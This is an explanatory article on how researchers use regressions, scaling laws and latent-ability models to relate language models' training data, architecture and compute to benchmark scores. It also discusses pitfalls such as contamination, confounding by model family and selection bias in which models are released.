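The errors for GSM8K, HumanEval and Lambada are in percentage points of accuracy. The other three tests use the Brier score multiplied by 100. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A model that gives 70% to the right option and 10% to each of three wrong ones has a Brier score of 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12, or 12 after multiplying by 100.

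All the improvements were statistically significant over 50 random seeds. But each seed only split the same 92 models differently, so this is weak evidence of how well the method would work on other models.

For LogiQA2, the selected features were the share of web text and three measures of the model's own generated text. None of these is architectural, but this is weak evidence that architecture doesn't matter for logic, because all 92 models are dense transformers. Liu and colleagues excluded mixture-of-experts and state-space models. The LogiQA2 result also depends on the software used to build the trees. The error rose from 4.60 to 8.29 with a different program, although the two programs gave similar results on most other tests.

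The recorded percentages are probably too coarse to capture the text that matters for logic. A category such as "web text" includes both celebrity news and worked proofs, and experiments on mid-training have found that worked solutions have large effects. A 3% improvement therefore does not mean that data matter little for logic.

### Estimating a corpus from what a model writes

Some of these percentages were also unavailable for many of the 92 models. Liu and colleagues therefore had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from a prompt that contained only the marker for the start of a text. A base model learns how probable each token is in its training text, so when it writes freely, the kinds of text it produces should roughly match the mix in its corpus. If 30% of the documents in a corpus were code, a model that imitated the corpus perfectly would write code about 30% of the time.

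GPT-4o-mini discarded incoherent texts and sorted the rest into categories. One of the researchers checked the classifier on 258 documents from known corpora and agreed with it on 85.8%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.746:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers then tested the whole procedure on models trained on the Pile, the SmolLM corpus and RefinedWeb, which are all open corpora. The correlation between a category's share of the corpus and its share of the generated text was 0.916 for web text, 0.83 for reference works, 0.82 for academic writing, 0.68 for code and 0.37 for books.

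The figure for web text is limited evidence because there were only three corpora, however many models had trained on each. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate percentages. If the share of code in every model's output were half the share in its corpus, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. Liu and colleagues gave the estimates to the regression as additional features rather than using them to fill in missing percentages.

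The generated texts can hint at how familiar a model is with a task. From an empty prompt, Qwen2-72B wrote a reading exercise about the price of film tickets, with multiple-choice questions. A base model that writes exam questions unprompted has probably been trained on a lot of them. Models trained on synthetic data, such as Microsoft's Phi, also used more question words than others. The classifier groups reading exercises with encyclopedias, court documents and subtitles as reference works, so the estimated share of reference text cannot show how many exercises a model was trained on. The method also requires a base model, which rules out many closed models.

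### Code and architecture

Models with more than about 20% to 25% code in their training text did better on HumanEval but worse on several language tests, including ARC Challenge and Lambada. Liu and colleagues suggest 15% to 25% as a compromise. They tested this by training models with 460 million parameters on mixtures with 10%, 20%, 25% and 30% code. Going from 10% to 20% lowered the loss on HumanEval from 1.53 to 1.35 and raised the loss on Lambada slightly, from 3.406 to 3.419. The share of code made almost no difference to the loss on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, which stayed between 2.293 and 2.300 for all four mixtures.

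The experiment was small, with one short run per mixture, but it supports the main trade-off. It also shows that regressions of this kind are a sensible way to choose hypotheses to test in same-data comparisons.

The estimated effects of architecture were modest. Liu and colleagues corrected them for the tendency of noisy results to look large. On average, models with rotary position embeddings, which represent the order of tokens, scored 1.5 points higher than models without them. The difference was 2.3 points for RMSNorm, which keeps internal values within a stable range, and 3.4 points for grouped-query attention.

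The last figure, 3.4 points for grouped-query attention, is suspicious because developers do not generally adopt this technique to improve accuracy. It saves memory by making parts of the attention calculation share stored information. It is also common in recent models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which use rotary embeddings and RMSNorm and have newer training text. The calculation controlled for size and number of tokens but not for the composition of the corpus, so the 3.4 points may largely reflect better data.

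### Observational scaling laws

Another approach describes each model by a few underlying abilities instead of a long list of features. Psychologists have long analysed human test scores this way. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in language models, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

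Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, related models' abilities to the computation used to train them. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on tests such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component reflected all the tests and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasized mathematics and code, and the third emphasized programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97%.

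Within each family f, the ability S of a model rises with the logarithm of its training computation C:

S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f

The slope θ_f is the rate at which the family gains ability as computation increases, and ν_f sets its starting level. For the first component, this line fitted well in families with consistent training (R² above 0.9). A second equation converts the abilities into a score on some other test:

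score ≈ σ(β · S + α)

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and β gives the weight of each ability.

Ruan and colleagues also express a model's ability as the computation that a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match it. Suppose Llama 2 follows S = 2·log₁₀ C − 40, and another model reaches S = 6 with 10²² operations. Llama 2 would need 10²³ operations, so the other model is ten times as efficient.

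The equations predict well. Ruan and colleagues fitted them to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2-7B and predicted the scores of 30 larger models. They also used weaker models' results to predict GPT-4's performance on tests of AI agents, and they published their formulas in advance to check them against later releases.

But accurate prediction does not reveal why one family is more efficient than another. In the simplest case, the family term is

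ν_f = a + b·A_f + c·D_f + d·R_f

where A is the architecture, D is the training data and R is the rest of the recipe. The whole family shares the same values of all three, so its scores reveal only their sum. In the earlier invented example, a mixture-of-experts family would have a ν 14 points above that of a dense family, with no sign that only 2 of those points came from the architecture.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, began to help Phi and DeepSeek-Coder models at lower levels of computation than it did other models. Ruan and colleagues take this as a sign that pre-training data affect how models scale. This is plausible only because outsiders know that Phi trained on synthetic text and DeepSeek-Coder on code. The same pattern in a model family with an undisclosed corpus would have no clear explanation. Ruan and colleagues also acknowledge that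 they do not account for contamination, so a model family trained on the tests would look efficient.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, argue that estimating a separate slope for every family and test leads to poor predictions. Their model uses the same slopes for all families:

S = α_f + β · x

Here x contains the model's size and number of training tokens, and α_f is the family's own contribution. They state that models in a family typically share a training procedure, data sources and architecture, so α_f combines the same influences as ν_f.

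Cai and colleagues treat α_f as a random draw from a distribution that does not depend on x. If developers with better text also tend to train on more of it, the estimated effect of quantity will include some of the benefit of quality. They also count fine-tuned versions as separate families, giving 170 families for 285 models. Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct count as independent even though they share a pre-training corpus, so the analysis has fewer independent observations than it appears to.

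### The base model as a statistical control

A regression can avoid differences between corpora by comparing only models with the same base. Suppose the fine-tuned versions of one base model score about 40% on following instructions and 10% on mathematics, and the versions of a stronger base score about 60% and 30%. The two skills look closely related in the combined data, even though they may be unrelated among versions of the same base.

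*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model as a common confounder. Jin and colleagues used the scores of more than 1,500 models on six tests to look for causal relations between abilities. Their main analysis covered fine-tuned versions of four base models, two from Llama and two from Qwen. They assume that the abilities affect one another linearly, with strengths that can differ between base models, and that each test measures the same mixture of abilities for every base model.

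The researchers found a chain in which general reasoning affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematics. To test the second link, they fine-tuned three base models on about 500 examples of following instructions, and scores on hard mathematics problems rose. Some gains in mathematics after fine-tuning may therefore come from following the question's instructions better, which fits the evidence on answer formats in Qwen models. The first link is less certain, because adding two more base models to the analysis changed the first ability in the chain from general reasoning to a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following.

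Contamination could violate the assumption that a test measures the same thing in every model. If a Qwen base model has memorized some of the mathematics problems, the test partly measures memory in Qwen models and something else in Llama models.

Controlling for the base model also cannot help compare architectures. All versions of a base model share its architecture as well as its training corpus, so the control removes differences in both. It suits questions about fine-tuning, where the base model is the main source of confounding.

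### Disputes over ability, size and computation

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main ability found by observational scaling laws is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns also objects that the method ignores measurement error, so its estimates of ability fit the particular tests too closely. Kearns proposes an alternative in which size influences abilities and each score is a noisy measurement of them. On results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, the alternative predicted scores on left-out tasks more accurately. It helps separate ability from size, but an undisclosed corpus can still influence the estimated abilities.

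In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimate what fine-tuned models can achieve with a given amount of pre-training computation. Using about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones, they fitted a curve that 98% of models should fall below. On four of six tests, including two of reasoning, between 96% and 100% of later models fell below the curve. On hard mathematics problems, newer models exceeded it more often.

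For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated upper limit on mathematics scores rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. The number of parameters was the same, so these rises must have other causes, such as better data, longer training, new fine-tuning methods or leaked questions. The regression cannot separate them. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models that used more computation often scored lower than those from other families that used less, as one would expect if families differ in more than scale.

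Missing scores are another problem. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected public results and found no score for 76.7% of the possible combinations of model and test. Observational scaling laws need a set of tests with scores for nearly every model. Even when limited to the eight tests with the most scores, they predicted missing results less accurately than BenchPress, the paper's own method, which uses whatever scores each model has.

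### Which models enter the comparison

Developers decide which models to release and how much to disclose about them, and this can make architecture appear to affect scores when it does not. Suppose a new design has no effect on average, scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, and developers release models with the new design only if they score above average. The released models will then average about 4 points above the true mean. Liu and colleagues' correction for noisy results does not cover this, and they note that nobody can observe the unreleased models. Jin and colleagues' data have a similar bias, since people fine-tune and submit Qwen models more often, probably because the gains are large.

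The small number of independent families also makes prediction look easier than it is. Seventeen of Liu and colleagues' 92 models are Pythia models, trained on the Pile or a deduplicated version of it. The researchers do not mention keeping families together when they split the data, so the trees probably predicted the scores of many Pythia models after being fitted to others. A tree could use the percentage of books to separate Pythia models from the rest and predict a typical Pythia score, even if books had no effect on reasoning. Leaving out a whole family at a time would better test whether the features help predict the score of a model from an unfamiliar family.

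Researchers cannot include most of the newest closed models in these regressions. Liu and colleagues required both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, and companies such as OpenAI and Google do not disclose the size of their flagship models. Ruan and colleagues could place GPT-4 on their scale of abilities from its test scores, but they could not estimate its efficiency without knowing its training computation. Extrapolating from the disclosed models is risky because the largest model in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* has 110 billion parameters, and decision trees would predict much the same result for a model ten times that size.
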